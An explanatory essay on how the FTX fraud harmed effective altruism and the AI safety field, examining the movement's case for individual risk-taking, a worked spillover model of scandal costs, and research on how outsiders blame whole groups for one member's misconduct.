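# When one member's failed bet harms a whole movement: FTX, effective altruism and AI safety

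## Effective altruism, AI safety and the collapse of FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, leaving its customers, investors and lenders about $11 billion short. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then the best-known donor to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. He is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud. Almost nobody else in the movement was involved in what he did, but the collapse harmed many of them through cancelled grants, lawyers' letters and a damaged reputation. It also cast doubt on the view, held by many in the movement before 2022, that individual altruists should take large risks because a movement with many members can absorb any one failure.

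### Effective altruism and its tie to AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) began in 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the idea as treating charity like a maths problem whose answer is lives saved or good done per dollar. The movement grew through the 2010s in universities, philanthropy and online communities, and its early causes included malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. It has no membership roll, and people belong by taking the pledge, going to the conferences or using its reasoning to choose their jobs. Their average age was 32.4 in a 2024 survey that Forlini cites.

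Several of the best-known effective altruism organisations were legally part of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of linked charities, one in the UK and one in the US. EV included the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups; 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; Giving What We Can; and a number of smaller projects. Each project had its own name and staff, and many outsiders had never heard of EV.

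Effective altruists came to AI safety through longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. If advanced AI might escape human control, preventing that would do a great deal of good by the movement's standards, because it would benefit everyone born afterwards. In the mid-2010s, few donors outside the movement would pay for such work. Open Philanthropy, a large EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). EA-linked groups have funded AI safety research ever since. Many adherents also took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which Forlini attributes to their belief that AI could do humanity both great good and great harm.

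The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It overlaps with effective altruism, but many of its members have no tie to the movement. The worry is older than effective altruism, and the British mathematician I. J. Good was writing in 1965 about machines that surpass their makers. Since then the field has drawn in machine-learning researchers, company staff and civil servants, many of whom came to it through their own work. Anthropic shows how unclear the boundary can be. Scribner notes that *Time* found deep ties to effective altruism among the company's early staff and funders, though neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. Many effective altruists, in turn, work on global health or animals and have no particular interest in AI.

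Concern about AI has spread well beyond both groups. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Very few of those people can be effective altruists. Funding makes the boundary between the two groups hard for outsiders to see, because a researcher may have taken an EA-linked grant for an AI project and have no other connection with the movement.

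### Bankman-Fried, Alameda and the Future Fund

The movement's early career advice included "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The reasoning was that a banker who pays for several charity workers may do more good than one more charity worker. MacAskill made this case to Bankman-Fried, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Bankman-Fried followed the advice by joining Jane Street, a Wall Street trading firm. He left in 2017 and, after a short spell at the Centre for Effective Altruism, started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been the Centre's president. Mac Aulay and a group of colleagues quit in early 2018, in part over concerns about Bankman-Fried's business ethics.

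In 2019 Bankman-Fried launched FTX, a crypto exchange. Customers of an exchange deposit money or crypto, trade with one another, and pay a fee on each trade, so the exchange should make money whether prices rise or fall. FTX's terms of service did not allow it to use the deposits for itself. Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and Alameda, a trading firm that made bets with its own and borrowed money and was one of the larger traders on FTX. The conflict of interest was obvious, and some people in the crypto business complained about it well before 2022.

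FTX was once the second-largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). It advertised during the Super Bowl, and its co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, testified before Congress. Estimates of his wealth peaked at $26 billion, nearly all of it in stakes and tokens whose price depended on FTX doing well. He said he meant to give almost all of his wealth away. Scribner fairly calls him the movement's "standard bearer", since newspapers wrote about him when they wanted an example of earning to give.

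The FTX Foundation was Bankman-Fried's philanthropic arm. Its Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, made grants for long-term causes, including AI safety. The philosopher Nick Beckstead ran it with a small staff, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. The fund announced that it would give at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, a huge sum for fields in which a few million dollars could sustain a whole research group. It made grants quickly and also gave outside people budgets to award grants on its behalf. By September 2022 it had committed about $160 million to recipients ranging from large charities to individual researchers and students, many of whom had never dealt with FTX the company.

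### The collapse

By then FTX no longer held all of its customers' money. FTX's programmers had allowed Alameda's account, unlike any ordinary customer's, to fall far below zero without the exchange closing out its trades. In effect, Alameda could borrow from depositors without asking them. When crypto prices fell in mid-2022 and Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back, it repaid them with customer deposits. As Neumeister reports, the appeals court later wrote that Bankman-Fried had used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank", and had spent customer funds on property, political contributions and investments while assuring those customers that their money was safe.

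FTX collapsed over ten days in November 2022. On 2 November the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, which showed that much of the firm's wealth was in FTT, a token that FTX had created. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said that Binance would sell its FTT. The token's price fell and customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX. FTX could not pay them all, and on 8 November it stopped withdrawals. Binance offered to buy FTX that day and backed out the next.

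On 10 November the whole Future Fund team, including MacAskill, resigned. They told grantees that the fund would probably not honour many of its committed grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy in the United States on 11 November, and Bankman-Fried stepped down as chief executive. Police in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, arrested him a month later.

Bankman-Fried stood trial in New York in the autumn of 2023, and three of his closest colleagues, who had pleaded guilty, testified against him. In November the jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. According to Neumeister, Kaplan refused to give Bankman-Fried credit for the chance that some of them would get money back.

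### The appeal, the pardon request and the repayments

On 12 June 2026 the federal appeals court in Manhattan upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction, his sentence and an order to forfeit $11.02 billion. The defence had complained that the trial judge kept out evidence that his investments were sound and that everyone would have been repaid in time. The appeals court answered that this would have been no defence. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that FTX customers were victims of fraud from the moment he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". The judges relied on Supreme Court authority that a person who uses a material lie to get someone's money commits fraud even if he does not want the victim to lose money.

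On that reasoning, FTX would have been a fraud even if all of Alameda's bets had paid off. Bankman-Fried took enormous risks with other people's money and lied to them about it. The case is therefore an awkward test of what a movement suffers when a member takes a lawful risk and loses.

Bankman-Fried also asked for a new trial, which a judge denied. He applied to President Trump for a pardon, and the Justice Department had listed the application on its website by early June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026). On 10 September he petitioned the Supreme Court. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that he asked whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind and whether so "crushing" a fine is constitutional. The government's response was due on 16 November, and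 as of late October the court had not set a date for deciding whether to hear the case. On 20 October he was still in Lompoc Federal Prison in California, where he told *The Economist* that FTX's collapse had been "a run on the bank".

FTX's repayments have gone better than people expected in 2022. FTX (2026) announced a fifth payout to creditors, of about $900 million, for 31 July 2026. That payout will bring the total received by customers whose claims the estate has accepted to 105% of what FTX owed them, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). Part of the money came from FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic, in which it had invested about $500 million before the crash. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the crypto industry, says the profit on that stake helped substantially to repay customers in full.

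"Whole" here refers to the dollar value the estate gives each claim, based on prices on 11 November 2022, when the crypto market was close to its lowest point in years. A customer who had left one bitcoin with FTX gets back slightly more than its price that day and has missed the rise since. Some customers objected to this, as Bankman-Fried's petition acknowledges. The 105% rate also applies only to accepted claims. EconoTimes points out that the estate is still working through disputed ones, so the figure does not mean that every customer has been paid.

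### Three kinds of harm to people outside the fraud

Customers, investors and lenders suffered the direct losses. Three other kinds of harm affected people who were connected to Bankman-Fried only by a shared cause, a grant or a label.

The most obvious harm was the loss of promised grants. The Future Fund had committed about $160 million by September 2022 and had already paid out part of it, so the unpaid commitments came to less than that. People had hoped for far more in later years, but that money had never been committed. Researchers lost salaries and new organisations lost their first budgets, as they would have if a donor had gone bankrupt without fraud.

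FTX's bankruptcy also exposed charities to legal claims on grants they had already received. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its estate can sue to recover certain payments made before the filing, known as clawbacks, to repay creditors. A charity could therefore have received an FTX grant in good faith, spent it on the agreed work, and then faced a demand to return it. Effective Ventures was in this position and settled with the estate. A charity can cut its plans if it loses a promised grant, but to repay money it has already spent, it must find another source, which in practice means other donors' gifts.

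Another kind of harm is damage to the reputation of people and groups that had no part in the fraud and may never have received money from FTX, such as a student running an EA group or a malaria charity that the movement recommends. Scribner writes that the conviction damaged the movement's reputation, but this is one reporter's judgement, unsupported by a measurement. Reputational harm is much harder to measure than a grant or a lawsuit because it consists largely of things that did not happen, such as donations that were never offered and applications that were never sent. For the AI safety field, a further link has to be established, because an engineer who works on AI safety and has no connection to effective altruism can lose standing over FTX only if outsiders think the field and the movement are the same group.

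## The case for individual risk-taking, and what changes when a failure costs others

The view that altruists should take more risk than other people grew out of articles about careers and investing. Someone who wants a comfortable life should usually prefer a good salary to a long shot at a fortune, because most of the fortune would add little comfort. Someone who wants to pay for vaccines could use all of it, so the long shot may be the better choice for them. Most long shots fail, but if a thousand people in a movement take them, enough will probably succeed to make up for the failures.

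This is the portfolio argument, and it depends on four premises. First, the good done has to rise nearly in proportion to the money or effort spent. Second, each member has to be small compared with the whole movement. Third, members' bets have to succeed or fail largely independently of one another. Fourth, the worst possible result of a bet has to be losing what the bettor put into it. Writers in the movement debated the first three premises for a decade before FTX collapsed, but they seldom wrote down the fourth, which matters most to everyone except the bettor.

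### Risky careers and the tenth vaccine

In *Salary or startup?*, written for 80,000 Hours in January 2012, Carl Shulman imagines a Google engineer tempted to spend his savings on starting a company. Shulman took his figures from the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, who followed thousands of American start-ups that had raised venture capital. In two thirds of them, the founders' shares ended up worth less than $1 million. The average founding team still earned $9.2 million, because about 2% of the firms produced roughly half of all the money that founders made.

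Hall and Woodward also calculated the guaranteed sum that the founders would value as much as this gamble. That sum depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful to them, which economists measure with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of zero, the last dollar is as useful as the first, and the gamble is worth its full $9.2 million. At 1 it is worth $2 million, and at 2 only $0.9 million.

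Shulman argued that an altruist who gives the winnings away is much closer to risk-neutral, because a tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child. Such an altruist can often treat a gift of $1,000 as no better than a one-in-ten chance of giving $10,000. Most of the $9.2 million then counts, so a career that looks poor to an ordinary engineer looks good to an altruistic one. Shulman's argument applies only if the donations don't become huge compared with the cause they support.

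In February 2022 Bankman-Fried applied similar reasoning to far larger sums, in an interview with Robert Wiblin that 80,000 Hours (2022) released that April. He told Wiblin that doing good never runs into diminishing returns, since "more good is more good". Money might have diminishing returns, but he guessed that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good things to fund. Wiblin said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual, but that "from an altruistic point of view, it's not so crazy". He said an altruist should "kind of want to just be risk neutral", meaning that only the average result should matter. Bankman-Fried completely agreed.

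He had founded FTX on a calculation of this kind, judging it well worth starting even though it would probably fail. Alameda, his trading firm, was already doing well. He thought he had at least an 80% chance of building a better exchange than the existing ones, but he had no idea how to find customers, so he put the overall chance of success at 20%, which was more optimistic than anyone else at the company. The existing exchanges were making perhaps a few billion dollars a year, so a 20% chance of becoming the biggest was worth about $400 million a year. He reduced that to perhaps $100 million because FTX might succeed without becoming the biggest.

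The premise about returns is much weaker at that scale. Tomasik (2013) argued that donors should be roughly neutral about risk when they give to large charities that can keep expanding, but averse to it when they give to small start-up charities, partly because the first money does more good than the money that follows. AI safety in 2022 was closer to the small charities. A donor who brings billions to such a field will fund the best projects first and have to spend the rest on worse ones.

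80,000 Hours now makes this concession itself. In its article *Be more ambitious*, co-founder Benjamin Todd calls it reasonable to give up a guaranteed $2 million of donations for a 20% chance of $20 million, but not obviously a good idea to give up a guaranteed $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion. The second example is badly chosen, because a 20% chance of $10 billion is worth exactly $2 billion on average, so even a risk-neutral donor would have no reason to take it. The underlying point is sound, since $10 billion is harder to spend well than $1 billion.

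### Small bettors and independent bets

In the same interview, Wiblin introduced Bankman-Fried as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. Wiblin also cited Todd's 2021 estimate that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's style of philanthropy. Bankman-Fried's fortune at its peak was more than half that size, and it depended on one business.

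An invented example shows why it matters how much of a movement's money is at stake. Suppose a donor repeatedly bets everything on double or nothing, with a 60% chance of winning each time. Each bet raises the average result by 20%, so a donor who cares only about the average never stops. After ten rounds the average has grown about sixfold, but all of it comes from a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times the original sum, and in the other 99.4% of cases the money is gone. If a thousand small donors each did this with their own savings, the movement would be much richer, because about six of them would end up with enormous fortunes. But a single donor who did it with most of the movement's money would almost certainly leave the movement with very little.

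Independence is harder to judge. In *Risk-aversion and investment (for altruists)* (2013), Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, rejected his own "knee-jerk response" that an altruist should be risk-neutral because his investments are minuscule next to those of all the world's philanthropists. Most donors have more to give when share prices rise and less when they crash, so a small donor who owns the same shares as everyone else cannot rely on the others to fill the gap when his own money runs short.

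Christiano still favoured taking risks, for other reasons. Ordinary investors seemed so cautious that risky shares paid about three percentage points a year more than safe bonds. Start-ups offered a further opportunity, because their success depends largely on the company itself and only weakly on the stock market. Founders cannot easily insure themselves against failure, since a founder who was paid the same either way would have little incentive to run the company well. Most people therefore dislike this risk and pass over some good ventures, which altruists could take up.

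The argument was more careful than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Christiano had dealt with the most obvious objection nine years before FTX failed. But he was considering the loss of money available to a cause, and in his account a failed start-up costs only what people invested in it.

### What a failed bet can cost

Shulman's article treats failure in the same way. If the engineer's company folds "with nothing to show for it", he cuts his spending a little and goes back to writing software. Bankman-Fried multiplied FTX's odds of success by the size of the payoff and deducted nothing for the harm its failure might do to anyone. Wiblin's question to him was also about his own giving. Asked how likely it was that things would fall apart and he would end up giving away less than $1 billion, Bankman-Fried put it below 10%, though he would not say it was below 1%.

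Todd came closest to stating the premise outright in an earlier version of *Be more ambitious*, which held up Bankman-Fried as a model of aiming high. He warned that attempts to do good can leave the world worse off, and advised readers to modify or abandon plans that might do serious harm. He contrasted such attempts with start-ups and investing, where normally the most you can lose is your original investment and "the risk is naturally capped". By that reasoning, founding a start-up like FTX was the safer kind of bet.

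This is usually right for a company's shareholders, because limited liability means they can lose only what they invested. But a company can owe far more than its shareholders put in, and then its lenders and customers bear the rest. Limited liability also doesn't protect people whom outsiders associate with the founder.

The current version of the article no longer mentions Bankman-Fried or capped risk. 80,000 Hours has also moved the advice to rule out seriously harmful paths into the opening summary, and now warns that success in finance or politics may corrupt people. It has kept the main portfolio argument, that if thousands of readers took on projects with a 10% chance of success, hundreds would succeed.

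In 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, first published in 2018, Todd explained that a member who does something widely seen as bad damages the whole community's reputation, and that this damage is often bigger than the effect on the member. Economists call such effects on others externalities. The article says that a major scandal is perhaps the most likely way for effective altruism to suffer a serious setback, a warning that a note in the text dates to 2017. Around the same time, 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* said that downsides are "relatively capped" in some areas of life, but that people can do a great deal of damage by accident in important and neglected fields.

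The organisation that encouraged people to take risks had therefore also accurately described how failure can hurt others, in its articles about cooperation and accidental harm. The earlier *Be more ambitious* lists a ruined reputation among the dangers, but only the reader's own, which would make it hard to try again.

### Adding the cost to others

One way to write the value of a bet to the whole group is:

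Value to the group = pG − (1 − p)s − qkV

Here p is the chance that the bet succeeds, G is the gain if it does, and s is the stake that the bettor loses if it fails. A founder would normally consider only these terms. The spillover, qkV, is the expected loss to members who had no part in the bet. V is the value of everyone else's work, k is the share of that value that a scandal would destroy, and q is the overall chance that the venture leads to a scandal. q includes scandals at businesses that appear to be succeeding, because a company can make money while deceiving its customers.

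Suppose a founder has a 10% chance of making $1 billion for good causes and will otherwise lose $10 million. Everyone else's work is worth $5 billion, and a scandal would destroy 20% of that. These figures are invented for illustration. The chance of success is worth $100 million on average and the chance of losing the stake subtracts $9 million, so the bet has an expected value of $91 million, not counting harm to others. A scandal would cost the other members $1 billion, a hundred times the founder's stake.

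| Chance of a scandal | Expected cost to other members | Value of the bet to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $91m |
| 2% | $20m | $71m |
| 9.1% | $91m | about $0 |
| 10% | $100m | −$9m |

A founder who leaves out the spillover calculates a value of $91 million in every row. That can lead to a poor choice even when the risky venture is worth doing. If the founder could instead run a safer project worth $75 million, with no chance of a scandal, the group would be better off with the safer project whenever the risky venture's chance of a scandal was above 1.6%. The founder would still choose the risky venture, because $91 million is more than $75 million.

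This argument is compatible with expected-value reasoning, since the formula is itself an expected-value calculation, and with taking risks in general. A bet worth $71 million to the group, for a stake of $10 million, is excellent. Spillover adds a loss to the calculation, but the person making the calculation has little reason to count it.

A selfish founder has almost no reason to count the harm his failure would do to other members, but an altruistic one should count it, because he wants their work to succeed too. Todd suggests that this is why communities with shared aims ought to handle externalities better than markets do. But the founder's accounts don't show the donations other charities would lose, and he has to estimate the chance of a scandal at his own company, which few founders would put high enough. If any member can go ahead alone, the decision also tends to fall to whoever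 is most optimistic, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

### Fifty founders

Nine bets in ten fail, so a single founder will probably lose. If fifty founders independently make bets with the same odds, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 0.5%, and on average five succeed. The portfolio argument relies on this protection, which holds when losses are private.

Diversification evens out the losses that stay with each founder, but it makes a scandal that harms everyone more likely. If each of fifty ventures has a 2% chance of causing a scandal, the chance that all fifty avoid one is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, so the movement has a 64% chance of at least one.

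On these figures, the group should take the fifty bets despite a 64% chance of a scandal, and prepare for one. The bets are worth $4,550 million before counting harm to other members. Scandals would do about $1,000 million of expected damage, leaving the group some $3,550 million ahead. But if one scandal would wipe out all of the other members' work instead of a fifth of it, a 2% chance of scandal would be enough to turn each bet into an expected loss of $9 million.

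Much therefore depends on whether a scandal does proportionally less damage to a larger movement. Todd thinks it usually does. A bigger community has more people to harm, but each member makes up less of its image, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. In the example, a movement ten times as large would lose 2% of its value instead of 20%, so the cost would stay at $1,000 million. He makes an exception for negative stories that spread widely, because a single memorable case can affect how people see a community of any size. If the larger movement still lost 20%, its size, which was supposed to make it safer for members to take risks, would instead raise the cost of one scandal to $10,000 million. A founder's bet would then stop being worthwhile once the chance of a scandal passed 0.9%.

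New fields may be especially exposed. 80,000 Hours warned in *New article* (2018) that the first people to work on a neglected problem have a disproportionate influence on its reputation and on whether others join. In a talk on avoiding accidental harm, Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer, who both worked in effective altruism organisations, gave the example of AI safety, where the personal reputation of the first person to speak about safe AI may become linked to the idea itself.

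Bankman-Fried funded AI safety and was far from the first to speak about it, so their point applies to him only loosely. The AI safety field also needs its own calculation, because a scandal that reduces the movement's value by a fifth might reduce the field's by a twentieth, or not at all. The formula also can't establish whether outsiders really do blame a whole group for one member's conduct, which requires evidence.

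### Spillover and correlated losses

People often discuss spillover together with the problem Christiano raised, in which many donors lose money at once. Both undermine the idea that a large movement can absorb any failure, but they work differently.

Losses are correlated when they have a common cause. In 2022, cryptocurrencies and many technology shares crashed, including Meta and Asana, which lost most of their value. Much of the fortune behind Open Philanthropy, the movement's other very large funder, came from those two companies. Bankman-Fried did not cause that fall, which would have reduced the money available to effective altruism even if FTX had been honest and solvent. Spillover can happen without a common cause, as when a malaria charity with careful managers and donors whose savings are safe loses support because of something a crypto founder did.

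Suppose the fifty founders' companies all succeed or fail together, and none causes a scandal. Their bets are still worth $4,550 million on average, but the chance that they all fail rises from 0.5% to 90%. Correlation widens the spread of results without changing the average amount of money. The wider spread matters because money has diminishing returns. The movement would have far more than it could spend well if the companies succeeded, and would be desperately short if they failed. Spillover lowers the average itself, so it would do harm even if every extra dollar did as much good as the last.

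The remedies differ as well. Donors can reduce correlation by owning different assets, such as bonds when other donors' wealth is in technology companies. In 2022, a fund in safe bonds would have kept most of its value while others shrank. But the choice of investments doesn't change what the public thinks of the label that donors share, and moving money from one member's company to fifty others creates more places where a scandal might start.

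### When a success helps the others

A fair calculation has to include the benefits members bring one another. Todd gives the example of Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and advises new companies. It took off after two of its companies, Airbnb and Dropbox, became household names, which gave it credibility with investors and founders. Dalton and Vollmer make the same point about charities. Someone who sets up an effective charity for the global poor helps its recipients and may also make people more positive about giving to effective charities in general.

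The formula can account for this with one more term, phV, where h is the share by which a success would raise the value of everyone else's work. In the invented example, a success that made the others' work 2% more valuable would add $10 million to the bet's expected value, because the founder has a 10% chance of achieving it. A 4% increase would add $20 million, enough to cancel the expected cost of a 2% chance of scandal. Above 4%, a founder who ignored the effects on other people would be too cautious.

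So it is not obvious in advance whether spillover will do more good or harm. Todd thinks the harm weighs more because bad stories are more memorable and spread further than good ones, but he offers this as a judgement and does not measure it. In cases like FTX, the earlier benefits can also become a liability. While Bankman-Fried was rich and admired, the movement benefited from its association with him, and 80,000 Hours used him to show readers what ambition could achieve. After November 2022, that same association harmed the movement. 80,000 Hours now introduces its old interview with him by noting that it had presented him as a positive example and adding, "To say the least, we no longer endorse that." Y Combinator's gains from Dropbox would have been reversed in the same way if Dropbox had turned out to be a fraud.

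### The objection that fraud is not a bet

A defender of the portfolio argument can reply that FTX is irrelevant to it. Shulman and Christiano were writing about people who start companies or buy shares, whereas Bankman-Fried took his customers' deposits and lied about it. On this view, a scandal is something a person chooses to cause, not a chance event, so a founder who is not going to commit fraud can leave it out of the calculation.

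Much of this is correct. Most start-ups fail, as Hall and Woodward's figures show, and the public does not think worse of software engineers because of it. If Alameda had lost only its own money, effective altruism would have lost a donor and suffered a few mocking articles. The damage that followed FTX was done by a crime, so it cannot be used to estimate the harm from an honest failure or to argue against risky careers in general.

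The objection also shows that the formula leaves out the losses of FTX's customers, because it measures only value to the group and they were not part of it. A member who used it to decide whether to commit fraud might conclude that they should if the prize was large and the chance of being caught was small. But the customers never agreed to the bet, and the wrong done to them does not depend on what happens to the movement afterwards. The formula is useful only for choosing among ethically acceptable actions.

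Decisions about lawful risk should take the chance of misconduct into account, so the objection goes too far in excluding it. A founder may be sure of his own honesty, but a movement that encourages thousands of people to start risky ventures can reasonably expect some of them to do wrong, even though each wrongdoer will be to blame. Insurers similarly allow for arson when they price policies. The movement's advice also raises the chance of a scandal if it puts more people in situations where cheating is tempting.

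The owner of a company that can no longer pay its debts has little left to lose. One more large bet could save the business, and if it fails, lenders and customers bear the extra loss. He has a similar reason to hide the losses while he hopes to recover them. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The usual example is the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, when many insolvent lenders went on to make riskier loans with insured deposits. Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings Bank, hid his losses in a secret account and kept increasing his bets to win the money back, until the losses bankrupted the bank in 1995.

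In the invented example, nine ventures in ten fail. If scandals arose only from failures, a 2% overall chance of scandal would mean that one failed founder in 45 had covered up the failure or gambled with other people's money. The bet would break even if about one in ten did so. That rate seems very high for ordinary start-ups, but it's harder to dismiss for firms that hold customers' deposits and can trade with them unseen.

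The evidence shows that losses sometimes lead to misconduct, but it is too weak to establish how often. Leeson and the savings-and-loan owners are famous because their concealment ended in disaster. Nobody keeps a similar record of the founders and traders who faced ruin and told the truth, who are probably far more numerous. Psychologists have found that people who are behind will often take gambles to get back to even that they would otherwise refuse. This fits the pattern, but it doesn't show that they would also steal.

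FTX supports the argument only in part. When Alameda was in trouble, it repaid its lenders with customer deposits, roughly as the theory would predict. But before that trouble began, Alameda already had a special right to run up debts on FTX, and Bankman-Fried's colleagues already doubted his ethics. These facts fit a different explanation, in which carelessness with other people's money came first and the losses only exposed it. If so, the lesson is more about whom the movement trusts to take risks than about how much risk its members take.

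Under either explanation, the most worrying founders are those who handle other people's money with little oversight. Shulman's engineer was going to spend his own savings on a company. If it failed, he had no customers' deposits to dip into and could go back to his old job. For someone in that position, the chance of a scandal is small, and the case for taking the risk is nearly as strong as it was in 2012. But by 2022 the movement was using the same argument to praise Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange held customers' deposits.

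## Why outsiders blame the whole group for one member's conduct

Someone deciding in 2023 whether to give money to a small effective altruism group had no practical way to check that its organisers were honest, but probably knew that the movement's most famous donor was a fraud. Judging the organisers by him would have been crude but quick, and people often judge strangers by the groups they belong to.

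Most research on this kind of blame concerns companies, because share prices and sales make the losses easier to measure. Firms that did nothing wrong often lose money when another firm's misconduct comes to light. The losses range from a fraction of 1% of a company's share price to about a third of its sales, though some competitors benefit. The harm a movement or research field should expect depends on which of these companies it most resembles.

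### How a group gets its reputation

Members of a group share a reputation when outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. People generalise from one member to the group, then apply that judgement to the other members. Because Bankman-Fried lied, they conclude that effective altruists may be liars, and that a student organiser may therefore be lying too.

The French economist Jean Tirole turned this reasoning into a formal model in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996), which he called a first attempt at the subject. An earlier version (Tirole, 1993) develops the example of corruption. In the model, a customer meets a supplier each year and gives him either a valuable job, which will harm her badly if he cheats, or a less valuable job that is safer for her. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest cheat when they benefit from it. The customer sometimes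 finds out that a supplier has cheated before, but often she doesn't, so she can't rely much on a clean record. She therefore also considers how common cheating is in the whole group.

Members of a group share a reputation only when outsiders know something, but not everything, about each member's past. A customer who knew each supplier's full history would have no need to consider the group, and if she could find out nothing, no supplier would gain by behaving well.

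In a hypothetical market, 30% of suppliers are always honest, 10% always cheat and 60% are opportunists. If a supplier has cheated before, a customer has a 50% chance of finding out. Each year, 10% of suppliers leave and newcomers replace them. Customers hand over the valuable job only if they are at least 75% sure the supplier will be honest.

If the opportunists behave well, a supplier with no known offences has a 94% chance of being honest. Customers trust him, and he has a reason to protect his record. If the opportunists cheat, the chance is only 44%. Customers then trust nobody, so a clean record doesn't help an opportunist and he may as well cheat. The same mix of people can therefore be trusted or distrusted as a group, depending on how its members behaved before.

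Suppose the trusted group has one bad year in which all the opportunists cheat. In Tirole's model they keep cheating afterwards, because their records are already spoiled. Newcomers arrive with clean records, but customers can't distinguish them from older suppliers whose offences never came out. Even if every newcomer among the opportunists behaved perfectly, a supplier with no known offences would have only a 53% chance of being honest in the first year, and that chance would not pass 75% until the seventh. A newcomer who faces six years of suspicion whatever he does may decide to cheat in the meantime. If the others do the same, trust doesn't recover in the seventh year, and customers go on distrusting the group long after the original culprits have left. A short crackdown doesn't help, because customers are still suspicious when it ends.

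This result may not carry over well to effective altruism. Customers in the model are right to remain suspicious because the newcomers really do cheat, but nothing suggests that students who joined the movement after 2022 became dishonest because people distrusted them. The model also starts from a year in which every opportunist cheats, whereas a handful of people carried out the fraud at FTX. One cheat among thousands should barely change a well-informed customer's view of the group, though it could greatly change the view of someone who knew almost nothing about the movement beforehand or who thought the cheat's conduct followed from its ideas.

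Tirole also describes groups that can protect their reputation by expelling people. A car buyer never learns who assembled her car, but the manufacturer can find out and dismiss careless workers, so workers have a reason to take care. Effective altruism has no membership roll, so it cannot expel anyone, although organisations within it can dismiss their own staff and refuse a donor's money.

### What innocent companies lose

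On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Warren Anderson, the company's chairman, called this "an industry issue". He had an obvious motive to spread the blame, but executives at other chemical companies also feared that the public would now hold any firm's accident against all of them.

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tested whether investors behaved as the executives feared. They studied 92 accidents that killed or injured someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal as too extreme. For five days after each accident, they compared the share prices of other firms, out of a sample of 735 with chemical operations, with the prices expected from the movement of the whole market.

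A company that had an accident lost about 1% of its value on average. Other firms in the same line of business lost about 0.3% after an average accident before Bhopal, about 1.1% between Bhopal and the end of the 1980s, and a negligible amount after that. The disaster at one company seems to have made investors treat later, much smaller accidents at other companies as worse news about the industry.

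The improvement after 1989 coincided with Responsible Care, a programme run by the industry's trade association. It required members to tell local people about the risks of their plants, and the companies gave thousands of plant tours. No outside auditor checked whether members followed the rules, and earlier research had found that they cut pollution no faster than other firms. Barnett and King nevertheless found that accidents at members' plants did less harm to the rest of the industry once the programme existed. Members were no better protected than non-members when an accident happened elsewhere, so the programme also benefited firms that had never joined.

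The figures from before Bhopal are the weakest part of this study, because only about 4% of the observations come from that period. Barnett and King also did not measure how much the companies told the public, so they inferred that openness made the difference from the timing and from whose accidents affected other firms. We also can't tell from share prices why investors sold. Investors may have suspected that other plants were just as dangerous, or expected new regulations that would cost careful and careless firms alike.

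Accounting scandals are a better test of suspicion, since governments rarely write accounting rules for a single industry. In *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct*, Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015) studied 84 cases from 2004 in which an American company had to correct its published accounts because of irregularities. They tracked the shares of 725 other listed firms on the day of the announcement and the day before. Firms in the culprit's industry lost 0.27% compared with firms in other industries, which had no measurable loss. Over five days instead of two, they found no significant effect.

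When the culprit's annual sales were below about $1 billion, other firms in the industry had no detectable losses. Above that level, their losses grew with the culprit's size. Larger bystanders also lost more than smaller ones. Paruchuri and Misangyi explain both results by familiarity, because investors think more readily of companies they already know.

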